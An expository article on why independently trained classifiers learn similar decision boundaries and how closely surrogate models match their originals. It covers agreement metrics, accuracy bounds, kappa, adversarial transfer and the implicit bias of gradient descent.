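# Why independently trained models learn similar decision boundaries, and how far a surrogate model agrees with its original

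## Decision boundaries and how agreement between models is measured

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, e.g. a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network labels most of the training examples correctly. Two networks that start with different weights end with different weights, but they often give the same answers, including some of the same wrong ones. A network trained only on another network's answers will also often match that network on inputs not used in the training.

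Both facts concern the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. If a bank replaces its credit model with an equally accurate one whose boundary differs, some applicants may get the opposite decision. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) give this arbitrariness as one reason to study disagreement, and the disruption that a changed model causes in systems built around the old one as another. Too much similarity is also a problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) starts from the premise that agreement between two models is informative only if they do not fail on the same items.

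### Class scores and ties

For each input x a classifier of this kind computes one number per class, the class score fᵢ(x), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that they can serve as class probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order and therefore has no effect on the label. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define the boundary as the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score:

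fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) ≥ every other class score at x, for some pair of different classes i and j.

With two classes, this is the set where both probabilities equal one half. With more classes, the two equal scores must also be higher than all the others. A clear photograph of a truck may get equal and very low scores for "frog" and "deer", but a small change to it will not switch the label. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define a boundary for each pair of classes as the set where fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0, which is equivalent wherever i and j are the two highest-scoring classes.

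An input of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is generally a surface of n − 1 dimensions. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Nobody can draw a surface of 3,071 dimensions, and projecting it onto a flat picture distorts distances. Researchers therefore mostly compare two boundaries indirectly, by running both classifiers on the same inputs and counting how often the labels differ. Inputs that the two classifiers label differently lie between the two boundaries.

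### Independent models, originals and surrogates

Two models are independently trained if each learned its task without using the other's outputs. They may differ in the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples), the sample of examples, or the architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers). Lei and colleagues distinguish variation caused by randomness in training on fixed data from variation caused by changing the data. Independent training does not imply that the models' errors are statistically independent, which must be measured separately.

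The other kind of pair consists of an original and its surrogate. The surrogate learns to reproduce the original's answers on a set of inputs called the query set. These answers may be top labels only, or soft labels, which give the original's probability for every class. Researchers often call the two models teacher and student, or target and substitute.

People build surrogates for several reasons. A small network that imitates a large one takes less compute to run, and Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trace the technique to the wish to put powerful models on small devices. A surrogate may also serve as an explanation. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, studies simple, readable models that approximate a complicated one near a single input. Other people want to test a model whose weights they cannot inspect, or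 to copy it without paying for the data and training. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, discuss both motives as security problems.

### Agreement depends on the inputs

The agreement between two classifiers f and g is the probability that they give the same label to an input x drawn from a stated distribution Q:

agreement_Q(f, g) = Pr[f(x) = g(x)], with x drawn from Q.

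Disagreement is one minus this number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists "churn" and "jitter" as other names for disagreement. Fidelity is agreement between a surrogate and its original. The subscript Q should stay because the same two classifiers can have almost any agreement, depending on where the inputs come from.

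A geometric case makes this concrete. A linear classifier through the origin has a weight vector w and assigns an input x to class +1 if the product w·x is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to w. Take two such classifiers whose weight vectors form an angle θ. Multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its label, so, as Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, notes, only the distribution of directions matters. Now let the inputs come from a round Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud centred on the origin with the same spread in every direction. Both labels depend only on the part of x that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors, and by symmetry that part is equally likely to point in any direction of the full circle. The boundaries appear in this plane as two straight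 lines that cross at angle θ. The labels differ inside the two opposite wedges between the lines, and each wedge takes up θ of the circle's 2π. Hence

disagreement = 2θ / 2π = θ / π.

*Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) gives the same formula for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. When two weight vectors are 10 degrees apart, their classifiers disagree on 10/180, or about 5.6%, of inputs and agree on 94.4%. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, but a small angle is more surprising when there are many. Two weight vectors drawn at random in 3,000 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, and their classifiers agree on about half of all inputs, so an angle of 10 degrees needs a common cause to explain it.

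Disagreement between the same two classifiers, still 10 degrees apart, changes when the inputs move. If the centre of the cloud shifts three standard deviations away from one boundary, at right angles to it, disagreement drops below 0.3%, because hardly any inputs still reach the wedges. If every input lies inside a wedge, disagreement is 100%. Moving a boundary can also change disagreement, but *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that it is at least θ/π as long as one boundary still runs through the centre of the cloud.

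Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, show the same dependence with trained models. They measured agreement both on held-out data and on points spread evenly over the whole input space (in practice, a box around the training data). In one two-dimensional example, a support vector machine and a small neural network each reached 94% accuracy but agreed on only 45% of the space. They also compared a pruned and an unpruned decision tree on 92 public datasets. Agreement on test data was mostly high, often above 0.7, whereas agreement over the whole space ranged from 0 to 1, with a broad peak between 0.4 and 0.7. On several datasets, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test data but less than 30% of the space. The pruning was severe, since the rule picked the last step of a sequence that ends with a single-node tree, so these numbers probably overstate the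 gap between two ordinary models.

Evenly spread points are not neutral either. With images, nearly all of the space is visual noise that no user will ever submit, and it is not obvious why disagreement there should count as much as disagreement about photographs.

An average can also hide poor agreement near the point being explained. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points on the boundary of a small neural network and measured the squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's. This averaged 0.0536 over the full neighbourhood, but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Only about 4% of the sampled points fall that close, so the poor fit there barely affects the overall average.

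### What accuracy alone requires

Suppose that two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ on the same distribution. This already restricts their agreement. Whenever both are right they give the same label, so each disagreement needs at least one error, and errors cover at most e₁ + e₂ of the inputs. In the other direction, whenever exactly one of them is right they must disagree, and this happens on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the inputs, since the worse model has that many errors in excess of the better one. Therefore

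1 − e₁ − e₂ ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|,

with zero as the floor if the error rates sum to more than one.

Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on between 80% and 100% of inputs. They agree on 80% if their errors never fall on the same input, and on 100% if they make the same errors with the same wrong labels. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With two classes, they also agree on that 1%, because only one wrong label is possible, so total agreement is 82%. With ten classes and wrong labels chosen evenly, it would be slightly above 81%.

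The range of possible agreement between two models shrinks as their accuracy rises. Two models with 99% accuracy must agree on at least 98% of the test data, so 98% agreement between them would not show any similarity beyond their accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates that replacing a model with 90% accuracy by one with 91% may change anywhere from 1% to 19% of the answers. Stanton and colleagues give an example of three models with 55%, 75% and 95% accuracy. The weakest and the strongest agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest agree on at least 70%. Someone who knew only the agreement figures might take the middle model for a better copy of the strongest, although all three were trained independently.

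What accuracy leaves open is the overlap of the errors. Write o for the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. With two classes,

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2o.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* points out that if two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the rate o at which both are wrong is 0.5% when their errors are independent, but can rise to 5% without any change in either model's accuracy. The formula gives an agreement of 86% in the first case and 95% in the second. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) concludes more generally that one cannot infer disagreement from test accuracy and has to measure it separately.

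Poor models can agree perfectly too. For models that output a number instead of a class, Eaton and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the average squared difference between the outputs of two models, and let MSE stand for a model's mean squared error. Then

D = 2 × (MSE of model 1 + MSE of model 2 − 2 × MSE of their average).

The amount by which averaging the two models' outputs would reduce the error measures exactly how much the models differ. If averaging would not reduce the error, the models give the same outputs on the distribution in question, even if both are inaccurate.

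These limits hold only on the distribution where the error rates apply. Santos and colleagues' two models with 94% accuracy must agree on at least 88% of their test data, which is compatible with agreement on only 45% of the whole space. Agreement can also be higher over the whole space than on the test data. In another of their examples, a logistic regression and a decision tree agree on 95% of the space but differ by 12 points in accuracy, which limits their agreement on the test data to at most 88%.

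### Correcting for chance

Since independent errors already give 82% agreement in the two-class case above, a raw figure needs a baseline. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that originally served to compare two human raters, supplies one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply it to a simple record of which items each model got right. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the errors are independent, the models will be both right or both wrong on a share

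c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. With c_obs for the share actually observed, kappa is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 when the two models' errors coincide as often as expected by chance, 1 when both models fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they share fewer errors than expected by chance. For two models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of items, κ = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. If their errors never coincide, c_obs is 0.80 and κ is about −0.11, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare image classifiers with people and found that the classifiers were much more consistent with one another than with people.

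Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ using a model in which the second classifier copies the first one's result with some probability and otherwise responds independently. If both classifiers have the same accuracy, κ equals that probability. In the example, if the second classifier copied half the time, both classifiers would be wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of items, which gives the 91% above.

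Kappa can be computed on the models' labels or on whether each label is correct. Klabunde and colleagues describe the more usual version, which compares labels and takes chance agreement from how often each model uses each label. For two balanced classes, chance agreement is then 50%, and two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors score (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. This high score comes entirely from both models being accurate. The version based on correctness gives 0 for the same pair, so it is the one to use when testing whether models agree more than expected from their accuracy. However, it counts two models as consistent when one labels a cat "dog" and the other labels it "truck".

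Kappa still depends partly on the models' accuracy. Between a model with 60% accuracy and one with 90%, it cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the worse model makes every error the better one makes. It is 0 if exactly one model is perfect and undefined if both are. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items, so small differences in kappa between pairs of models are often just noise.

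### Three grades of copying

Jagielski and colleagues rank several meanings of "copying" a model, which differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest goal is equal task accuracy, where the surrogate is right as often as the original, though not necessarily on the same inputs. Fidelity is harder because the surrogate must give the same labels as the original, including its mistakes, on inputs from a specified distribution. The hardest goal is functional equivalence, which requires identical outputs on every possible input and therefore implies 100% fidelity on every distribution.

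A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity can differ when the original makes mistakes. If the original is 90% accurate, a surrogate with perfect accuracy has 90% fidelity, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity is 90% accurate. A surrogate that is also 90% accurate can have any fidelity from 80% to 100%, by the bounds above. High fidelity may therefore come from the task rather than from imitation. To test for this, Stanton and colleagues propose training a second surrogate in the same way on a different, independently trained original, and checking how well it matches the first original. If it matches as well as the first surrogate does, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task.

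Networks with different weights can compute the same function. In a network built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. Queries can therefore at best narrow the original down to a large family of networks that all compute the same function. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. Most work on surrogates therefore reports fidelity on a distribution, where the achievable level depends on the query set and how the surrogate is trained. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that use model explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) still find both agreement on a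 query distribution and full equivalence as aims in the literature.

### Three explanations

Separately trained models may place their boundaries close together because the data determine the boundary: any method that fits the examples well must place it roughly where the classes meet. Another explanation is that the learning method determines it, because many functions fit the same examples and a given architecture and training procedure tends to produce some of them more often than others, a tendency known as inductive bias. A third view is that much of the boundary is undetermined, because many different boundaries fit the training data and the held-out test data equally well (underspecification), and chance factors such as the random seed determine which one a model learns.

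These explanations predict different results when something changes. In the table, "sampled region" means the part of the input space that the training data cover. A surrogate's training data are the queries and the original model's answers to them.

| Explanation | Different training data | Different architecture or training procedure | Inputs outside the sampled region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data determine the boundary | The boundary follows the data, in much the same way for every method | Little change in agreement | Agreement falls for all pairs, as no data hold the boundaries in place |
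| The learning method determines it | Models from the same method stay alike if the new data still leave several boundaries open | Agreement falls, even on identical data | Models from the same method go on agreeing, and others part |
| Much of it is undetermined | A new sample, or only a new seed, moves the boundary where the data leave room | Not much more change than a new seed causes | Agreement falls even between models that differ only in their seed |

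The third column combines architecture and training procedure, which experiments should vary separately. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that the training procedure affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. A study that varies the architecture but keeps the training procedure fixed may therefore find high agreement without ruling out the second explanation.

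## The case that the data determine the boundary

Two collections of photographs of the same ten kinds of object contain different pictures but largely the same regularities. In both, wheels distinguish trucks from frogs, and photographs of aeroplanes tend to be bluer than photographs of dogs. A classifier can be accurate only by using regularities like these. If every dataset for the task contains them, two networks trained on different datasets should rely on the same ones and draw nearly the same boundary, even if their architectures differ.

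The argument holds only if there are enough data to separate regularities from chance features of the sample, and if those regularities leave only one good place for the boundary. The second condition is harder to establish.

### Two samples and one classifier

The statistical version is easiest to follow for a linear model. Suppose that each input x consists of d numbers and that its true score is w*·x plus random noise, where w* is a fixed weight vector. A learner that sees n examples, with n larger than d, and minimises the squared error arrives at w* plus an estimation error. A second learner with a fresh sample arrives at w* plus a different error. The two errors are unrelated, so they pull the two estimates away from w* in different directions, and both shrink as the samples grow. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural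 Networks*, derive the angle θ between the two estimates for large n and d:

cos θ = S / (S + 1/(n/d − 1)),

where S is the signal-to-noise ratio, i.e. the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the noise. The table gives the result for d = 200 and noise as strong as the signal (S = 1). If each learner turns the sign of its score into a label, the θ/π rule from the previous section gives the last column.

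| Examples per learner | cos θ | Angle | Inputs labelled differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 60° | 33% |
| 2,200 | 0.91 | 25° | 14% |
| 20,200 | 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |

Once n is many times d, quadrupling the data halves the angle. The learners need no contact with each other, because both are estimating the same w*. But the calculation assumes a single best weight vector and more examples than weights. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, so the case that the data determine their boundaries has to rest on other evidence.

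### A direction computed from the data alone

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for a direction in input space that anyone can compute without training a model, and to which accurate classifiers must nevertheless respond. For two equally common classes, +1 and −1, they take half the difference between the average inputs of the classes:

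δ = (average of class +1 − average of class −1) / 2.

They then shift every input a fixed distance along this line, towards the average of the other class.

Suppose a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b makes no errors. Its score is positive on class +1 and negative on class −1, so the average size of the score, |f(x)|, is half the gap between the two classes' average scores, which equals w·δ. This must be positive, so w and δ form an angle of less than 90 degrees, which is the alignment condition. A shift of length t along δ changes the score by t(w·δ)/|δ|, so an input reaches the boundary after a distance of |f(x)|·|δ|/(w·δ). When this distance is averaged over all inputs, w·δ cancels and leaves |δ|. The boundary of every error-free linear classifier therefore lies at the same average distance from the data along δ, namely half the distance between the class averages.

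The result is weaker when some inputs are misclassified. Let e be the error rate, R the length of the longest input and Δ the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The average distance is at most |δ| + 4eR/Δ if Δ is positive. A few misclassified inputs with extreme scores could in principle make Δ negative, so alignment must now be assumed. Tramèr and colleagues support this assumption by experiment. On their task, every linear or quadratic model without alignment had low accuracy.

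To include other models, they write a classifier as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into a list of features. For a quadratic model the features are products of pairs of pixels. For a neural network they are the outputs of the last layer but one. The argument above now applies to the features, with δ replaced by δ_φ, half the difference between the classes' average features. It remains to check that the shift of the input moves the features the right way. Split the change in the features into a multiple α of δ_φ and a multiple β of a perpendicular vector of the same length. The theorem states that the shift changes some of the classifier's answers if Δ is well above the error rate and

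average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|,

where y is the true class, so that −yα measures progress towards the other class. The proof is slightly too generous. It lets the perpendicular part contribute in proportion to 1 − Δ, whereas the geometry allows √(1 − Δ²). At Δ = 0.51 the factor in front of |β| should be 1.7 and not 1.0, so the condition needs more room than the paper gives it.

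All quadratic models share the same φ, and the paper finds that this φ meets the condition for telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. One check therefore covers every accurate quadratic classifier for the task, as one check covers every accurate linear classifier. A neural network learns its own φ, so each trained network needs a separate check. The next table gives the measured effect of a shift of length 4. The shifted digits are still easy to read, though some show a faint trace of the other digit.

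| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

The direction was chosen without using any model, yet three of the four models get about half or more of the shifted digits wrong, which is good evidence that the data fix part of the boundary. The exception is the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the image. It was the most accurate of the four and kept most of its accuracy after the shift. On all ten digits, with a shift that changes each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the linear model's accuracy fell to 2% and the convolutional network's only to 66%. How much the shift harms a model's accuracy therefore depends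 heavily on the architecture. The theorem also concerns only one direction out of the 784 that an MNIST image has, and Tramèr and colleagues themselves built an altered digit set on which linear and quadratic models rely on different cues.

### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extend the argument to deep networks and to patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as any function f from an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero. With classes y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training treats both kinds alike,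 since both reduce the error. If non-robust features belong to the data, independently trained networks will learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will transfer to others.

Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled to a person. They take a training image from CIFAR-10, choose a wrong class, perturb the image slightly until an already trained network assigns it to that class, and store it under the wrong label. When the wrong classes were random, a new network trained only on these images still labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

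In a harder version, the wrong label depends on the true class, so that all dogs, for example, carry the label of the next class in the list. A network that relied on the visible content would then mislabel every test image of a dog. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on such a set made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this set, as one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

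### Replies and later experiments

Perturbing an image towards a random class may add a faint trace of that class's visible features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear model on ten features that are provably robust. The model reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label set but only 6.8%, which is below chance, when trained on the other set. So some of the 63.3% comes from ordinary visible features, and 43.7% is the safer figure.

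*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a more basic objection. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% test accuracy. In another experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled went on to classify MNIST digits with 91% accuracy. On this reading, the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the perturbations are not needed. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their own result holds across architectures, so the new network must be acquiring features rather than weights, as they had claimed.

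Both sides can be right, but the objection limits what the experiment can prove about independent models. The new network is a surrogate because it learned from another network's answers. Its accuracy shows that non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs, but not that two networks trained separately on the true labels rely on the same ones. The evidence for that comes from adversarial examples that transfer between such networks.

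Transfer is not universal either. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found many perturbations that change one network's answer while ten others with the same architecture keep the true label. These changed the first network's answer in 98.6% of cases but a freshly trained network's in only 0.8%. Ordinary perturbations of the same size changed the freshly trained network's answer in 52.1%. In Nakkiran's version of the relabelling experiment, a new network trained with the non-transferring perturbations learned nothing about the real task, with a test accuracy of 2.5% against 23.7% for ordinary perturbations. So each network's boundary has irregularities close to the data that other networks do not share. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed all perturbations use features of the data, and that the failure to transfer and the failure to help a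 new network learn the task occur together, as their account predicts.

A toy problem from Nakkiran suggests where such dents can come from. Each image is nearly all white or nearly all black, and 10% of the examples are mislabelled. A simple linear boundary tolerates a change of 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted almost all of the 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. Although the classes followed a very simple rule, the network had bent its boundary to fit quirks of the training sample.

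Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common it is for a successful perturbation to exploit a dent in the boundary that is particular to one network. For each successful perturbation of a CIFAR-10 network, they compared how far it moved the average output of four other networks, trained from different seeds, with how far those outputs usually differ between images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks' outputs hardly change, and a score of 1 means that they change as much as they would for a real change of class. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of successful perturbations scored below 0.10. At 3/255 the share was 39.6%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. This suggests that the boundary is mostly particular to the network close to an image and mostly shared a little further out.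 The share also depends on the training procedure, since a method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights cut it to 27.8% at 1/255.

Crawford and colleagues take a high score as a sign that a perturbation alters features of the data, but all the networks they compared had the same architecture and training procedure. Any tendency produced by that shared setup would raise the score just as much. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already compared different training methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Besides training networks on labels, they used three techniques that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches, and then added a linear classifier. They divided the accuracy reached from non-robust features alone by the accuracy reached from normal images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was as low as 0.307 for one technique, whereas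 for robust features it never fell below 0.791. Perturbations transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different techniques, even when the architecture was the same.

This result is the most damaging to the strong form of the view. The photographs were the same throughout, but what the networks had in common still depended on their training task. A defender can reply that the labels are part of the data, so only networks given the same labels should agree. That is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that faint features are there for any learner to find. The result is much less damaging to that claim when it is made about robust features.

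### The same examples in the same order

Agreement during training gives further evidence. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained groups of networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and recorded which images each network got right after each pass through the data. At almost every point in training, either nearly all of the networks in a group labelled a given image correctly or nearly none did. If the networks had made errors independently, the share of networks that got each image right would have formed a bell curve around the average accuracy.

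They then gave each image a score for how early a group of networks learns it. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern architecture, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, although AlexNet got 45% of the images wrong and ResNet-50 only 24%. The stronger network first learned what the weaker one could learn, then went on to harder images. Splitting the training data among groups hardly changed the order, so the order does not depend on the particular sample.

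All of this fits the view that the data determine the boundary, but two further results complicate it. First, the common learning order vanished on some artificial tasks, such as sorting striped patches by angle and colour or separating two overlapping Gaussian clouds. It also vanished when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of real photographs, so that the networks could only memorise them. Networks therefore do not share an order on every task, and something in natural data must produce it. Second, AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a rather different order from the networks, with a correlation of only 0.35. Its lower accuracy does not explain the difference, because using features from a pretrained network raised its accuracy sharply but reduced the correlation to 0.05. The shared order therefore comes from natural data and neural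 networks together.

### A common path through training

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, tracked networks throughout training. They represented a network at each moment by the class probabilities it assigned to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Training traces a path from "ignorance", where all classes are equally likely, towards "truth", where every image has its correct label. They trained 2,296 configurations that varied in architecture, size, optimiser and seed, and saved 151,407 points. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between these points, and for 63% on test images.

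Part of this similarity is built in, because all paths start near the same point and successful ones end near the same point. The paths could still have differed in between, but mostly they did not. Mao and colleagues tested why by training networks on synthetic inputs. The paths stayed close to a few dimensions whether the inputs varied mainly in a few directions, as natural images do, or equally in all. A common starting point strengthened the effect. When a few directions dominated the inputs, even networks with very different starting points soon joined the same path. Mao and colleagues therefore credit both the structure of the data and the shared start. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models, which can be analyzed exactly, to argue that the cause is the low dimension of the task rather than any lack of flexibility in the networks.

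In Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, Pratik Chaudhari, one of the researchers, explains the common path by networks "finding the same relevant features", and suggests that details of design matter less than people think. The paper's results support this only in part. Architecture separated the paths more than any other factor, and more so on test images. The fully connected networks had a median error of 1.5% on the training images and 39.7% on the test images, compared with 0.0% and 9.6% for the large residual networks. By the bound in the previous section, two networks with these test error rates can agree on at most 70% of the test images, although both fit nearly all of the same training data. Networks can therefore follow a common path through a few dimensions and still have quite different boundaries.

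### Similar internal representations

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that representations converge as models improve, even between image models and text models. If so, the data would shape these representations as well as the boundary. However, similar representations do not guarantee the same boundary, because the last layer can still divide the same arrangement of inputs in different places.

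Umar and Laio examined when this convergence occurs. In linear networks, small nonlinear networks and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, cleaner data always made the representations more alike, but more data did not always do so. Similarity fell to a minimum near the point where the network can only just fit every training example, including the noise, and rose again beyond it. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from separate sets of images but started from the same weights, so those results probably overstate how similar fully independent networks would be.

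They also conclude that similarity is separate from performance on new inputs, since networks with equal error could differ in how well their representations matched. For linear networks with n larger than d, whether this holds depends on how error is measured. If the error on new inputs is divided by the variance of the true score, it equals r = 1/(S(n/d − 1)), and the formula at the start of this section becomes cos θ = 1/(1 + r), so cos θ falls as r rises. A comparison between architectures supports their conclusion more firmly. On a task with a linear solution, a nonlinear network usually had a higher error than a linear one, yet the linear network's representation could be predicted better from the nonlinear network's than the other way round.

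With fewer examples than input dimensions, the formula for two linear learners changes to

cos θ = (n/d) × S / (S + 1/(1 − n/d)).

Even without noise, the cosine cannot exceed n/d. With 100 examples in 200 dimensions and noise as strong as the signal, the cosine is 0.17, which means an angle of about 80 degrees and different labels for 45% of inputs. In this case, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples exactly. The formula describes only the shortest, which training finds when it starts from very small weights.

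## The case that the learning method determines the boundary

When many boundaries fit the training examples, something else must determine which one a model learns. In the linear case just described, it was training from very small weights. The view that the learning method determines the boundary extends this explanation to nearly all of deep learning. On this view, countless functions fit any realistic training set, and independently trained models agree because their architectures and training procedures select among those functions in the same way.

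*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies a task small enough to count the functions that fit the training data. Each input is a string of seven bits, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each. If the training set contains 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit it perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would be right on about half of the other inputs, and two such learners would agree on about half. If networks trained on the same 64 examples agree more than that, they must arrive at some of these functions more often than others.

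### Why gradient descent finds the widest margin

The clearest case is a linear classifier w·x, whose boundary passes through the origin, trained on data that some weight vector w classifies without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this case with points in the plane, including (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in class +1 and their mirror images (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) in class −1. Every weight vector at an angle between −18° and 108° from the horizontal axis classifies these four points correctly. Two vectors near opposite ends of this range are almost 127° apart, so by the θ/π rule they disagree on about 70% of inputs from a round Gaussian.

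The margin of a boundary is its distance from the nearest example. It is largest when w points at 45°, because all four examples then lie √2, or about 1.41, from the boundary. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, ends up pointing this way from any starting point. The proof is easiest to follow with the exponential loss,

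L(w) = sum over the examples of exp(−y(w·x)),

where y is the class, so that y(w·x) is positive when the example is on the correct side.

No finite w minimises this loss, because once w labels every example correctly, making it longer raises every y(w·x) and lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore lengthens w without limit, and the starting vector becomes negligible compared with what training has added.

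Each step adds to w a multiple of

sum over the examples of exp(−y(w·x)) · yx.

Each example contributes its vector yx, with a weight that shrinks exponentially as its score improves. Suppose w is (3, 0), which points at 0°. The score of (0.5, 1.5) is 1.5 and that of (1.5, 0.5) is 4.5, so their weights are 0.22 and 0.011. The example nearer the boundary counts about twenty times as much, and adding a multiple of (0.5, 1.5) turns w towards 45°. If w were steeper than 45°, the other example would have the larger weight and turn it back. At 45° both examples count equally and their sum is a multiple of (1, 1), so w grows longer without turning.

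The same thing happens with more examples. As w lengthens, the gaps between the scores grow too, and the exponential makes the contribution of all but the nearest examples vanish. In the limit, w is a sum of the nearest examples, each with a non-negative multiplier, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

The result also holds for the logistic and cross-entropy losses that most classifiers use, because they too fall off exponentially. But convergence is slow. For almost all datasets, the gap to the final direction after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps can take a million steps.

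Changing the training procedure can change the boundary. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes that with a squared loss, the solution that training converges to depends on the starting point. Soudry and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. After two million passes through the data, Adam had fitted every example but reached a different separator from the one gradient descent found. The data and the type of model were the same, so the difference must come from the training procedure.

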